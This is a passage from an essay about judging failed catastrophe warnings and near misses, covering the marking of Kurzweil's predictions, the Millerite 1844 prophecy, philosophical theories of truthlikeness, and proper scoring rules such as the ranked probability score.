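Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to independently mark Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. The marks split roughly evenly between true and false, which Armstrong thought was a good result for predictions made ten years ahead. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with more than thirty volunteers and more than a hundred predictions for 2019, and false marks clearly outnumbered true ones. He also published how much the volunteers' marks differed on each prediction, which a person marking his own work cannot do.

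Kurzweil's explicit partial credit explains little of this disagreement. Without credit for the 12 late predictions, his success rate would still be 78%, far above what the volunteers found. The rest must come from his generous reading of the predictions he called entirely correct, or from the volunteers' strict reading. For example, Kurzweil expected people to create most text by dictating to computers by 2009. A generous judge could count this as correct because good dictation software existed by then, but a strict judge would say that the prediction was about what people did, and most still typed. An "entirely correct" mark can therefore include more leniency than a "partially correct" one, and readers can't see it.

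Outside judges also disagree with each other. Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for Holden Karnofsky, then running the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Arb separated near misses and ambiguous cases from plain successes and failures. Asimov and Clarke were right somewhat less than half the time, and Heinlein was right about a third of the time. Karnofsky concluded in 2022 that the track record of futurists seemed "fine". Later that year Dan Luu, a software engineer, reviewed a longer, different list of futurists by a stricter standard. He counted fewer than one in ten of Ray Kurzweil's predictions as right, and found most of the others on his list about as bad.

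Kurzweil's success rate therefore ranges from under 10% to 86% depending on the judge, though the judges did not all mark the same predictions. Luu's standard is the harshest, but not necessarily the best. A judge who fails every prediction with one wrong detail is back to all-or-nothing marking, which discards information about what the prediction got right.

Even a success rate that everyone accepted would not show how hard the predictions were. Tetlock's chimp, guessing at random, gets a third of three-way questions right, but there is no such baseline for "people will dictate most text by 2009". Being right half the time would be remarkable if the predictions were bold and embarrassing if they were safe. Judges can estimate what an informed person would have expected at the time, but they have to do so knowing how things turned out.

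### A date kept and an event changed

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843. He used a verse in the Book of Daniel that says a sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller read each day as a year, took the sanctuary to be the earth and started counting in 457 BC. His followers expected the return by the spring of 1844, and when it didn't happen, many of them settled on 22 October.

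Nothing visible happened on 22 October. Miller admitted he had been wrong about the time but still expected Christ's return soon, an example of the off-on-timing defence.

Hiram Edson and a small group of other followers instead kept the date and decided they had misunderstood the event. They now said the sanctuary was in heaven, and that Christ had entered its inner room on 22 October to begin a new stage of his work. This became a doctrine of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which still teaches it.

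A judge who only counted matching features would give the revised claim an excellent mark, because its date is exactly right and its event took place as described. But the world would have looked the same on 23 October 1844 whether or not something had happened in heaven. The evidence was equally likely under both views, so the baseline formula gives the claim a credit of log₂(1), or zero. This does not refute the doctrine, which its believers accept on other grounds, though the doctrine does not make the original forecast correct either, because people who had sold their farms in the autumn of 1844 had not been expecting an invisible event.

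Miller's own reply is somewhat better as forecasting because he still expected an event that everybody would be able to see. But he no longer had a date by which he would admit to being wrong, so he could count each year without a return as a short delay.

### Separating credit from excuse

These cases suggest three tests for a claim of partial credit.

A warning should be stated before the event, in words a stranger could apply. Edson's group fails this test because it changed the meaning of "sanctuary" the morning after its prediction failed. Memory is a poor substitute for a written record. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and other people's as less accurate. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of AI development, gives dates and quantities, which makes it much easier to mark than a loosely worded argument. People still disagree,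 for example, about who won the 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky over how AI would arrive.

Fixing a warning's terms isn't enough, because judges still have to interpret them. Kurzweil's predictions were in print for years and still received very different marks. It helps if someone other than the warner does the marking, and if several people mark the same claims separately, so that readers can see which verdicts depend on the judge.

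Anyone who forgives a share of a warner's errors should forgive the same share for people who warned of something else and for sceptics who said there was nothing to worry about. If warners get some credit when a disaster almost happened, sceptics should get some when a disaster happened but almost did not. In Tetlock's Canadian case, both sides accepted that the vote was close, so the near miss can count. In the Soviet case, only one side thought the outcome was close, so a judge would need evidence about the coup itself before giving any credit.

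This test needs care, because a generous rule applied equally to everyone still helps a warner with more misses more than it helps her rivals, as it did the hedgehogs. The fix is to give credit for a miss only when independent evidence shows that it was near, rather than reducing the penalty for every miss.

A warner should be able to say what result would have counted against her, or would count against her now. This test is hardest for the defence that only the timing was wrong. "It will still happen" is a respectable reply if the warner gives a new date and accepts some loss of credit for missing the old one. Miller's followers were in this position in the summer of 1844, when they had a new date that could be proved wrong, and later was. After October, neither Miller nor Edson's group named anything that would have proved them mistaken.

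These tests allow partial credit, which is a reply to critics who might say they are too demanding because hardly any good warning would pass them. Molina and Rowland had not written down what would count as a hit, and the hole that formed over Antarctica was unlike anything they had calculated. But they had named the cause in print eleven years before anyone reported the hole, and the flights of 1987 could have proved them wrong. It is reasonable to credit their warning for the cause but not for the height, place or speed of the ozone loss.

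Most catastrophe warnings are harder to mark because they are speeches, essays or books whose writers never thought about being marked, and few state a deadline or a condition for failure. Marking them all as failures would punish people for writing normally, and accepting whatever reading their defenders now prefer would repeat what Edson did. A judge can instead work from what the warner wrote at the time, ask what result would have counted against the argument, and have somebody who disagrees with the warner check the answer. When the text is too vague to judge on some detail this way, the warner should get neither credit nor blame for it.

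## Whether one false prediction can be closer to the truth than another

Anyone who calls a failed warning a near miss assumes that one false claim can be closer to the truth than another. This seems obvious in simple cases. The solar system has eight planets, so someone who thinks there are nine is less wrong than someone who thinks there are nine billion. But philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to define closeness to the truth, or "truthlikeness", for claims with several parts, and most warnings have several parts.

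Suppose a natural respiratory disease spreads around the world. Warning A was that an engineered respiratory disease would spread around the world. Warning B was that an engineered disease, spread by some other route, would cause a local outbreak. Both warnings were wrong about the disease's origin, but B was also wrong about how it spread and how far, so almost anyone would say A was closer to the truth.

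### Popper's definition

The philosopher Karl Popper was the first to attempt a general definition of closeness to the truth. He thought that most scientific theories turn out to be false, so he needed a way to describe progress from one false theory to a better one. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson 2016) quotes him as wanting to be able to say "with a good conscience" that Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps not true, is a better approximation than Newton's.

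Popper compared everything that follows logically from each theory. On his definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if:

- every truth that follows from B also follows from A,
- every falsehood that follows from A also follows from B, and
- A has at least one extra truth, or B has at least one extra falsehood.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under Popper's definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give the proof in two steps in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, and both steps also apply to warnings.

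The first step shows that adding a truth to a false warning also adds a falsehood. Suppose a warner has claimed only that the next pandemic will be engineered, which is false. She then adds that it will be respiratory, which is true. Her warning now implies that the pandemic will be both engineered and respiratory. This is false because the pandemic will not be engineered, and her original warning did not imply it.

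The other step shows that removing a falsehood also removes a truth. Suppose she had warned of an engineered, local outbreak and now drops "local". Her old warning implied the statement "if the outbreak is engineered, it is local". In logic, an if-then statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false, so this one is true because the outbreak was natural. But it does not follow from "engineered" alone.

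Popper's definition therefore cannot rank A above B. With three yes-or-no features, each warning has 64 true consequences and 64 false ones, counting equivalent statements once. The definition also cannot rank any false warning above a statement that is true whatever happens, such as "the next pandemic will be natural or it won't."

If we compare theories only by the truths that follow from them, as Popper was tempted to do, a false warning always counts as closer to the truth when the warner makes it more specific, even if the added detail is absurd. "Engineered, respiratory, global and brought by Martians" would then count as closer to the truth than warning A.

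Other philosophers kept Popper's approach but restricted which consequences count. For example, Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) mentions proposals that compare only the axioms of two theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), one version that counts only basic statements, such as "it is respiratory", is almost the same as comparing features one by one.

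### Counting errors feature by feature

Tichý and another philosopher, Risto Hilpinen, separately proposed that a claim is close to the truth if the situation it describes resembles the real one. Tichý measured resemblance by listing basic features and counting how many differ between the two situations. With three yes-or-no features, there are eight possible pandemics, and each differs from the actual one in zero to three features.

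| | Origin | Route | Reach | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Natural | Respiratory | Global | 0 |
| Warning A | Engineered | Respiratory | Global | 1 |
| Warning B | Engineered | Not respiratory | Local | 3 |
| Warning C | Natural | Not respiratory | Local | 2 |

This is a feature checklist, and it gives the expected answer for A and B. Some features may matter more than others, and Oddie notes in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* that a judge can weight them. If origin counts three times as much as route or reach, the error scores are 3 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C, so C is now closer to the truth than A. But no weights can make B closer than A, because B repeats A's error and adds two more.

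A judge also needs a rule for features that the warner never mentioned. One option is to average the errors over every possibility that the warning allows, which counts each unmentioned feature as half an error. Another, from the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto, averages the smallest error count among those possibilities with the sum of all their error counts. Under both rules, a lower score is better.

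| Warning | Average errors | Niiniluoto's measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| "Respiratory", nothing else | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing at all | 1.5 | 6 |
| "Engineered", nothing else | 2 | 4.5 |
| B | 3 | 3 |

Averaging scores A above silence and B below it, which seems right. Under Niiniluoto's measure, with its two parts weighted equally, B scores above silence despite being wrong about everything, because it gets credit for being specific. Other weights can avoid this. But averaging also oddly gives A, which is false, the same score as a true warning that mentioned only the route.

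Schurz and Weingartner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complain that there is "apparently no objective way to decide between" the many possible rules. Philosophers also can't simply merge this approach with Popper's. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, proved that combining strong versions of the two brings back the result that no falsehood is closer to the truth than any other. For warnings, it is sensible to count each detail left blank as half an error, because someone guessing by coin toss would make half an error on average.

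A checklist also works when a fact is in dispute. If a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the disease was natural, and knows the route and reach, she expects 0.7 errors from A and 2.7 from B. The gap is two errors whatever she believes about the origin.

### Miller's translation argument

Miller objected in 1974 that the number of errors Tichý's method counts depends on the vocabulary. Tichý's own example was weather that could be hot, rainy and windy. Miller replaced "rainy" and "windy" with "Minnesotan" (hot if and only if rainy) and "Arizonan" (hot if and only if windy).

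The same construction works for pandemics. A disease has a "matched route" if it is both natural and respiratory, or neither. It has a "matched reach" if it is both natural and global, or neither. Miller's list is then "natural", "matched route" and "matched reach".

| | Natural? | Matched route? | Matched reach? | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Warning A | No | No | No | 3 |
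| Warning B | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Neither warning has changed, but on this list B is closer to the truth than A. B described an engineered disease that was neither respiratory nor global, so its origin "matches" its route and its reach, as the real disease's did. Changing the weights cannot reverse this ranking, because A has the same error as B and two others.

*Corroboration and uncertainty* (Eyre 2024) counts the errors for all eight possibilities in Miller's weather example. Only A and B swap error counts between the two lists, and the other six have the same count on both.

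Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either our list of terms or Miller's. Miller's terms look artificial to us because "matched route" combines two ordinary features, but somebody who grew up with them could make the same complaint about ours. To her, "respiratory" would be the compound term, meaning "natural if and only if the route is matched".

Laid out step by step, the argument is:

1. How close a warning comes to the truth depends on what it claims and what happened, not on the vocabulary that people use to describe them.
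2. The ordinary list and Miller's list describe the same eight possible pandemics, so every warning has an exact translation from one to the other.
3. The closer of two warnings is the one with fewer errors on a list of basic features.
4. Neither list is more basic than the other.
5. A has fewer errors on the ordinary list, and B has fewer on Miller's.
6. Therefore A is closer than B and B is closer than A, which is impossible.

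The error counts are simple arithmetic, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of the first four claims. Miller gave up the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another.

Numerical warnings have the same problem. *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* (Eyre, 2023) reproduces an example that Popper published in 1979 and credited to Miller. Two theories predict the quantities x and y. A scientist prefers to work instead with p = y − 2x and q = 2y − 3x, which contain the same information.

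| | x | y | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prediction 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Prediction 2 | 0.15 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2 |

Prediction 1 is closer on both x and y, but prediction 2 is closer on both p and q. Popper wrote that one was tempted to say "physics is tottering", although he was sure it was not. Stating predictions as probabilities may not avoid the problem, because *Accuracy, Language Dependence, and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* applies a variant of Miller's argument to probabilities.

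### Are some features more basic?

The most direct reply is that the ordinary list is more basic, because some features "carve reality at the joints" and others are arbitrary combinations. Oddie (1996) adds in *Truthlikeness* that arguments like Miller's would also undermine similarity, accuracy and even change, so anyone who believes in those needs basic features anyway. That is a good reason to think some features are basic, but it does not show which ones.

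Causes can help to identify dangers. Masks and ventilation work against respiratory diseases because of how those diseases spread. "Matched route" groups a natural respiratory virus with an engineered germ that spreads through water. They share no cause or remedy that explains the grouping, so it would not meet the causal test for whether two events are the same danger.

Several philosophers have appealed to causation in answering Miller. Northcott (2013), in *Verisimilitude*, proposes that a model is approximately true if it accurately captures the strengths of the causes present in a situation. He thinks such verdicts hold only for models of particular situations, not for general theories. Barnes, in *The language dependence of accuracy*, gave up on comparing false theories by accuracy and proposed comparing how sound the measurements behind them were. In a later paper, he argued that the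 idea of an approximate causal explanation allows for progress that does not depend on vocabulary.

Eyre's statistical reply is to measure each error against the uncertainty in the observations and to translate that uncertainty along with the prediction. He turns hot, rainy and windy into numbers and finds that the equivalents of A and B get penalties of 4 and 12, in both vocabularies. But he concedes that this assumes errors about heat, rain and wind are independent and equally large. If the errors were independent in Miller's vocabulary instead, B would get the smaller penalty.

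The disagreement is then about whether the mistakes in a warning were separate, which evidence can sometimes settle. A's author made one mistake, about the origin, and it appears as three errors on Miller's list because all three of his features depend on the origin. One could reply that B's author made a single mistake on Miller's list, which appears as three on ours. But people form beliefs about how a germ spreads, and hardly ever about whether its route "matches" its origin.

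But ordinary features are not always separate, and the parts of Rees's warning were not. The word "natural" can also be unclear, because a wild virus could escape from a laboratory that had collected it.

Anyone who scores warnings with a checklist has to justify its items. They should be able to say how each item could have turned out differently while the others stayed the same, and they should choose the items before they know which warnings would score better as a result. Otherwise they could split "engineered" into "altered", "from a laboratory" and "released on purpose", and count one mistake against a warner three times.

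### Does the purpose fix the features?

A judge could instead choose the features based on what she wants to know, without using Miller's list. A hospital planner cares about route and reach, so for her A has no errors and B has two. An official who regulates laboratories cares about origin, so for him A and B are equally wrong.

Purposes do not rule out Miller's list completely. Someone who had bet on the next pandemic having a matched route would have reason to care about that feature, and B would have served her better than A. The reply from purposes works because hardly anyone has such a purpose. That is probably because matched routes don't cause anything, so the reply depends partly on the causal reply.

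Judging warnings by the user's purpose also means that a warning no longer has a single mark. C, the warning of a natural, local outbreak that was not respiratory, is perfect for the laboratory regulator and wrong on both counts for the hospital planner. The judge therefore has to state the question at the top of the checklist and use the marks to answer only that question. For example, she cannot let A's defenders cite the planner's mark as evidence that A was right about laboratories.

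Tichý replied to Miller more radically, denying that the two vocabularies are translations of each other. In 1978 he argued that each list creates its own space of possibilities, in which different situations are neighbors. What happened is one step from A on the ordinary list but three steps away on Miller's, so the "same" situation cannot be the same in both. This avoids the contradiction but creates a serious problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two groups of researchers could look at the same weather and draw corresponding conclusions, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. On this view, two judges who scored a warning with different checklists would not be disagreeing, because they would be scoring different claims.

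### Does the verdict depend on context?

Douven argues in *Scoring in Context* that the same probabilities deserve different scores in different settings. David gives 10% to A, 50% to B and 40% to C, while Emma gives 50% to A, 10% to B and 40% to C. If the letters stand for candidates in an election and C wins, David and Emma seem to have done equally well. If they stand for exam grades and the student gets a C, David seems to have done better, because a B is closer to a C than an A is.

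Douven concludes that the right way to score probabilities depends on the purpose of the scoring and on whether some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. He was not replying to Miller, and his examples do not explain why grades have a natural order and candidates do not. Someone could define an odd ordering of grades, just as Miller defined odd features. Oddie has also proved, under certain assumptions, that rewarding this kind of closeness can conflict with rewarding honest probabilities.

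Still, Douven's distinction is useful for the individual rows of a checklist. The size of a disaster is like an exam grade. If two million people die, a forecast of one million is closer than a forecast of ten thousand. The route of transmission is more like an election. If a disease spreads through the air, a judge would struggle to say whether "through water" or "through blood" was the better wrong answer, unless she had a particular purpose, such as deciding which precautions would have helped anyway. She should give partial marks within a row only when she can rank the wrong answers and explain the ranking without mentioning who made which prediction.

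## Scoring rules that reward near misses

A judge who has ranked the wrong answers must still decide how many marks each one earns, and the obvious method gives warners a reason to mislead people. Suppose a warner expects a disaster this century and gives probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40% to the early, middle and late periods. A judge asks her to name one period and offers one mark for the right period and half a mark for an adjacent one. She can expect 0.6 marks if she names the middle period and 0.5 if she names either of the others, so she has a reason to name the period she thinks least likely.

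| Her answer | Marks if early (40%) | Marks if middle (20%) | Marks if late (40%) | Expected marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Late | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Her best answer is "middle", the period she thinks least likely. If only exact answers earned marks, she would say "early" or "late".

Half marks give the forecaster a reason to name her median, the period in which her running total of probability passes 50%. Her totals are 40%, 60% and 100%, so her median is the middle period. Moving her answer one period later gains half a mark if the disaster comes after her current answer and loses half a mark if it doesn't. She should therefore keep moving while she thinks there is more than a 50% chance that it will come later, and stop at the median. The argument holds for any number of periods, as long as each extra period of error loses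 the same number of marks.

This is fine if the judge wants a median. But most people who heard her say "the middle of the century" would think she most expected the disaster then. A warner who was certain of the middle period would give the same answer, so the judge couldn't tell the two warners apart.

Asking for probabilities instead of a single period doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the judge weights the marks for each period by the probability the forecaster gave it, then adds up the results. The forecaster expects 0.6 marks per unit of probability placed on the middle period and 0.5 per unit placed elsewhere, so she does best by claiming to be 100% sure of the middle.

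### The ranked probability score

The ranked probability score (RPS), which dates from 1969, gives credit for near misses without this incentive. It applies to outcomes that have an order, such as periods of time:

RPS = (P₁ − O₁)² + (P₂ − O₂)² + … + (Pₖ₋₁ − Oₖ₋₁)²

With k periods, Pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by the end of period i, and Oᵢ is 1 if it had happened by then and 0 if it had not. The last period drops out because Pₖ and Oₖ are both 1. A lower score is better.

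Each term is a Brier score for the yes-or-no question "Will it have happened by the end of this period?" The forecaster expects to do best on each question, and therefore on the total, by giving her real probability. The warner in the example expects a loss of 0.48 if she reports her beliefs and 0.80 if she claims to be sure that the catastrophe will happen in the middle period.

The half-mark scheme adds up the same gaps between P and O without squaring them, and takes off half a mark for each unit of the total. Squaring the gaps removes the forecaster's reason to exaggerate.

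*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) compares three forecasts of a wind farm's output, which is divided into five ranges from lowest to highest. Each forecast gives the third range a 60% probability, and the output falls in that range. The Brier score is the sum of the squared errors over the five ranges.

| Forecast for the five ranges | Brier score | Logarithmic score | RPS |
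|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 60%, 10%, 10% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 0%, 20%, 60%, 20%, 0% | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 20%, 0%, 60%, 0%, 20% | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

The last two forecasts tie on the Brier score because their errors are the same size, and the score doesn't depend on where the errors fall. On the RPS, the forecast that put its remaining 40% next to the truth has half the loss of the one that put it at the extremes. The nearer forecast has running totals of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, against perfect totals of 0, 0, 1 and 1, so its loss is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The other is off by 0.2 at all four points, so its loss is 0.16.

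For a quantity that varies smoothly, such as a date, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) replaces the sum with an integral:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by time x, and y is the time it happened. The expression 1[x ≥ y] is 1 from that time onwards and 0 before it. A judge can compare F(x) with 1[x ≥ y] to score a forecast of, for example, the date of an earthquake, without dividing the calendar into periods.

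The score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, so for dates it is a number of years. A warner who is certain of one date scores the size of her error. If a disaster comes at the start of 2034, a warner who was certain of the start of 2030 loses 4 years, and one who was certain of the start of 2033 loses 1. A warner who spread her probability evenly over the ten years from the start of 2030 loses about 0.93 years, slightly less than the one who was certain of 2033.

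A proper score removes only the incentives to misreport that come from the scoring itself. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013), in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, note that experts with a reputation to protect might stay close to the expected consensus, while experts with a reputation to build might overstate outcomes that they expect others to understate. A warner who wants to become famous therefore still has a reason to exaggerate, even under a proper score.

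### Oddie's theorem

The ranked probability score gives some credit for closeness, but less than many people would expect. Oddie proved the same of a very large family of proper scores.

He starts from an objection that the philosopher James Joyce considered in 1998. Suppose Copernicus was as confident that the Earth's orbit is a circle as Kepler was that it is an ellipse. Both were wrong, because the Moon and the other planets pull the Earth slightly off an ellipse, but Kepler was obviously closer. Joyce thought an ordinary score would show this if it covered all of their beliefs, because Kepler would have been right about related matters, such as whether the Earth's distance from the Sun changes with the seasons.

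Oddie tests this with weather that is either hot or cold and either rainy or dry. There are four complete descriptions, and fifteen possible answers once we include partial ones such as "hot", "hot or rainy" and "hot if and only if rainy". Suppose the day is hot and rainy. Someone who was certain of "hot and dry" made one mistake, and someone who was certain of "cold and dry" made two. But each is wrong about eight of the fifteen answers, so a score that counts every answer equally gives them the same loss.

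A judge who wants near misses to count must therefore give some questions more weight than others. The RPS does this by counting only the questions about whether the event has happened by a given time. Oddie asked whether any choice of weights could satisfy a principle he calls proximity, under which a forecaster who has spread her probability over several possible answers should not lose accuracy by moving all of it to the one closest to the truth.

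He assumes that the score meets the following conditions:

- The penalty on an answer falls as the forecaster gives more probability to a true answer, and rises as she gives more to a false one.
- Giving 70% to a true answer costs the same as giving 30% to a false one.
- The penalty is 0 for being certain and right and 1 for being certain and wrong.
- The total is a weighted sum of the penalties on all the answers. Answers whose distances from the others follow the same pattern get the same weight, and some weight goes to answers that could be false.
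- The score is proper.

The proof then has three steps.

1. Saying 50% must cost less than half the maximum penalty. Someone who believes 50% would expect to lose exactly half the maximum by claiming certainty, so honesty has to cost less than that.
2. Compare somebody who is certain of "hot and dry" with somebody who splits her probability equally between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". On the questions "Is it hot?" and "Is it rainy?", the certain forecaster is right once and completely wrong once, for a total of 1. The other forecaster says 50% to both, for a total below 1 (0.5 with the Brier score). She therefore does better, which breaks proximity because both of her answers were equally close to the truth. The same thing happens if the judge puts weight on any other kind of answer, except whether it is hot if and only if it is rainy. The two forecasters are equally wrong about that.
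3. Suppose the judge puts all the weight on that remaining question. Compare the certain forecaster with somebody who splits her probability between "hot and dry" and "cold and dry". The certain forecaster is completely wrong and gets the maximum penalty. The other gives 50% to the right answer and loses less than half of that, even though part of her probability is on the worst possible description.

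No set of weights satisfies proximity, so a judge using a score of this kind must give up either proximity or propriety. Oddie also let the weights depend on which description turns out to be true, and found that propriety still conflicts with a slightly stronger version of proximity.

Removing the limit on the penalty doesn't help. Under the logarithmic score, for example, a forecaster who is certain of a wrong answer gets an infinite loss, no matter how close that answer was to the truth. Oddie left open whether a score that isn't a weighted sum might work, though he thought it unlikely.

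### Certainty in a near miss

Two philosophers have replied that proximity is a bad principle, so breaking it is not a flaw in a score. In *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, Dunn (2018) imagines a forecaster on a day that turns out to be both rainy and windy. She gives equal probability to rain without wind, wind without rain, and neither, then becomes certain of rain without wind. Proximity implies that her accuracy has not fallen, but Dunn thinks it has, because she has overcommitted to one specific falsehood. He compares her to someone who goes from suspending judgement to firmly believing something false.

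Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, makes a similar point using a solar system with three planets. One person is certain that there are four, and another gives 50% to two and 50% to four. Each puts all her probability one planet away from the truth. Schoenfield applies a Brier score to statements of the form "there are at most this many planets", which is the same as the ranked probability score (RPS). The person with the even split gets a penalty of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the certain one gets a penalty of 1.

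Oddie's principle doesn't allow this ranking. Schoenfield replies that Oddie assumes a score should depend only on how much probability goes to the truth and how close the rest is to it. She thinks a good score can also depend on how evenly people spread their probability over false answers.

Her argument is more convincing for dates than for planets. Suppose a disaster comes in 2030, after one warner had been certain of 2031 and another had given 50% each to 2029 and 2031. Neither gave 2030 any chance. But someone deciding whether to finish their preparations by the end of 2029 would have learned from the second warner that they had a 50% chance of needing them by then, and from the first that they had none.

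The RPS can also give a better score to a forecast that is plainly further from the truth. Schoenfield gives an example with planets, and a simpler example has the same effect. Suppose a disaster comes in the third of five years.

| Forecaster | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Average miss | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6 years | 1.36 |
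| Edith | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 2.0 years | 1.04 |

Edith's forecast is Dora's with 40% of the probability moved further from the truth, yet it gets the better score, because Dora was certain that the disaster would come by the end of year 2 and Edith gave that only 60%. So the RPS isn't quite a score for closeness. Moving probability further from the truth is guaranteed to worsen the score only if the probability stays on the same side of the truth and everything else is fixed.

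Schoenfield shows that a score based on unsquared gaps would always favor Dora, because it favors the closer of any two forecasts that give the truth the same probability. But that score isn't proper. If a forecaster's evidence supports 90% for eight planets and 10% for one planet, her expected loss on the unsquared score is 1.26. Moving the 10% to seven planets, a number she knows to be wrong, lowers it to 0.78. With the RPS, the same change raises her expected loss from 0.63 to 0.69.

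In *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, Mărginean (2026) still hopes for a single score that combines probability and closeness. He makes two changes to Oddie's approach. The judge scores only the four complete descriptions of the weather, not all fifteen answers, and she chooses the weights after learning the truth. If the day is hot and rainy, she puts weight on "hot and rainy" and "cold and dry", and none on the near misses, "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". These changes block Oddie's proof, and certainty in a near miss now receives a smaller penalty than certainty in "cold and dry".

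Mărginean says that certainty in "hot and dry" should be penalized less than an even split between the two near misses, but his weights give them the same loss. The larger problem, which Oddie had pointed out, is that scores with such weights may not be proper. Suppose a forecaster believes 50% for "hot and rainy" and 25% for each description that differs from it in one feature. If the judge divides the weight equally between the true description and its opposite, the forecaster does best by claiming about 67%, 17% and 17%.

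### Whether wrong outcomes should count at all

Some statisticians think scores should not reward near misses. A score is local if it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithmic score is local, and for events with three or more outcomes it is essentially the only proper score that is.

Wheatcroft disagrees with Constantinou and Fenton, who argued in 2012 that the ranked probability score (RPS) was the right score for football. They reasoned that a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win, so when the home side wins, a forecaster should get more credit for probability placed on the draw than on the away win.

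| Forecast | Home win | Draw | Away win | Logarithmic score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 57% | 33% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.195 |
| β | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.200 |

Forecast α gets the better ranked probability score (RPS) even though it gave less probability to the actual result, a home win. Constantinou and Fenton agree with this ranking because they consider α "more indicative" of a home win. Wheatcroft replies that we learn little or nothing from a home win about how likely a draw was, so there are no grounds for rewarding probability placed on a draw.

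He tested the scores by simulation, using bookmakers' odds from 39,343 matches as the true probabilities and drawing results at random. He then compared a forecaster who knew those probabilities with a rival whose numbers were somewhat wrong. The logarithmic score identified the perfect forecaster most reliably. When the rival was only slightly wrong, the RPS did worst of the three scores, behind the Brier score.

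Wheatcroft's results are good evidence about long series of forecasts in which one forecaster is perfect. He leaves open which imperfect forecasts deserve a better score, and every catastrophe warning is imperfect. He also advises caution about his results for very small numbers of matches, and a catastrophe warning usually concerns one event.

Probability placed on the wrong outcome may also be better evidence of understanding in forecasts of dates than in forecasts of football results. Someone who expected a disaster in 2035 probably understood something about it if it came in 2034, because the same build-up of danger would make both years likely.

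Locality leads to harsh results with dates. Suppose a warner spreads her probability evenly over the days of 2035, and the disaster comes on the last day of 2034. She gets the same infinitely bad logarithmic score as a second warner who was certain it would come in 2135. Her CRPS is about four months, while the second warner's is about 100 years. A judge could avoid the infinite loss by scoring decades instead of days, but the result would then depend on where the decades begin.

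Dunn gives an example that counts against locality even when no dates are involved. In a pandemic version, the actual disease is natural, respiratory and global. A forecaster gives 80% to an engineered disease that is respiratory and global, 19% to a natural disease that is neither, and 0.3% to the truth. The remaining 0.7% is on natural diseases that are respiratory or global but not both. She then learns that the disease is natural, and updates her probabilities correctly.

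| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is natural | 20% | 100% |
| Probability that it is respiratory | 81% | 3% |
| Probability that it is global | 81% | 3% |
| Probability of the exact truth | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Logarithmic score | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Sum of Brier scores on the three features | 0.7 | 1.9 |

Her logarithmic score improves because she now considers the exact truth five times as likely as before. But she was mostly right about two of the three features, and now she is almost certain of two falsehoods. Dunn doesn't blame her, since she reasoned correctly from a true but misleading fact. He argues that her beliefs are now less accurate and that a local score cannot reflect this.

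### Storms in the wrong place

Scoring a weather forecast square by square on a map can penalize a near miss more than no warning. Suppose a forecaster predicts a storm in one square of a grid and it hits the next square. If the judge marks each square separately, she is wrong twice, once for the square where she predicted the storm and once for the square where it hit. A colleague who predicted no storm is wrong only once. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

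Neighborhood scores reduce the penalty for near misses by comparing areas instead of single squares. In a simple version, the judge takes a row of squares and replaces each value with the average of itself and its two neighbors. She does this for both the forecast and the actual weather, then adds up the squared differences between them.

| Forecast | Loss square by square | Loss with neighbourhoods of three |
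|---|---|---|
| Right square | 0 | 0 |
| One square away | 2 | 0.22 |
| Two squares away | 2 | 0.44 |
| Three or more squares away | 2 | 0.67 |
| No storm | 1 | 0.33 |

With neighbourhoods three squares wide, a warning that misses by one square scores better than no warning, and one that misses by two scores worse. Wider neighbourhoods would give credit for larger misses, so the judge needs a reason for the chosen width, such as how far people can travel to shelter.

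This score is proper if forecasters can give a probability for each square, because it squares the errors, as the RPS does. But if they must draw the storm in one square, they have the same incentive as under half marks. A forecaster who gives 40%, 20% and 40% to three adjacent squares expects a loss of 0.18 if she draws the storm in the middle square, the least likely of the three, and 0.22 if she draws it at either end.

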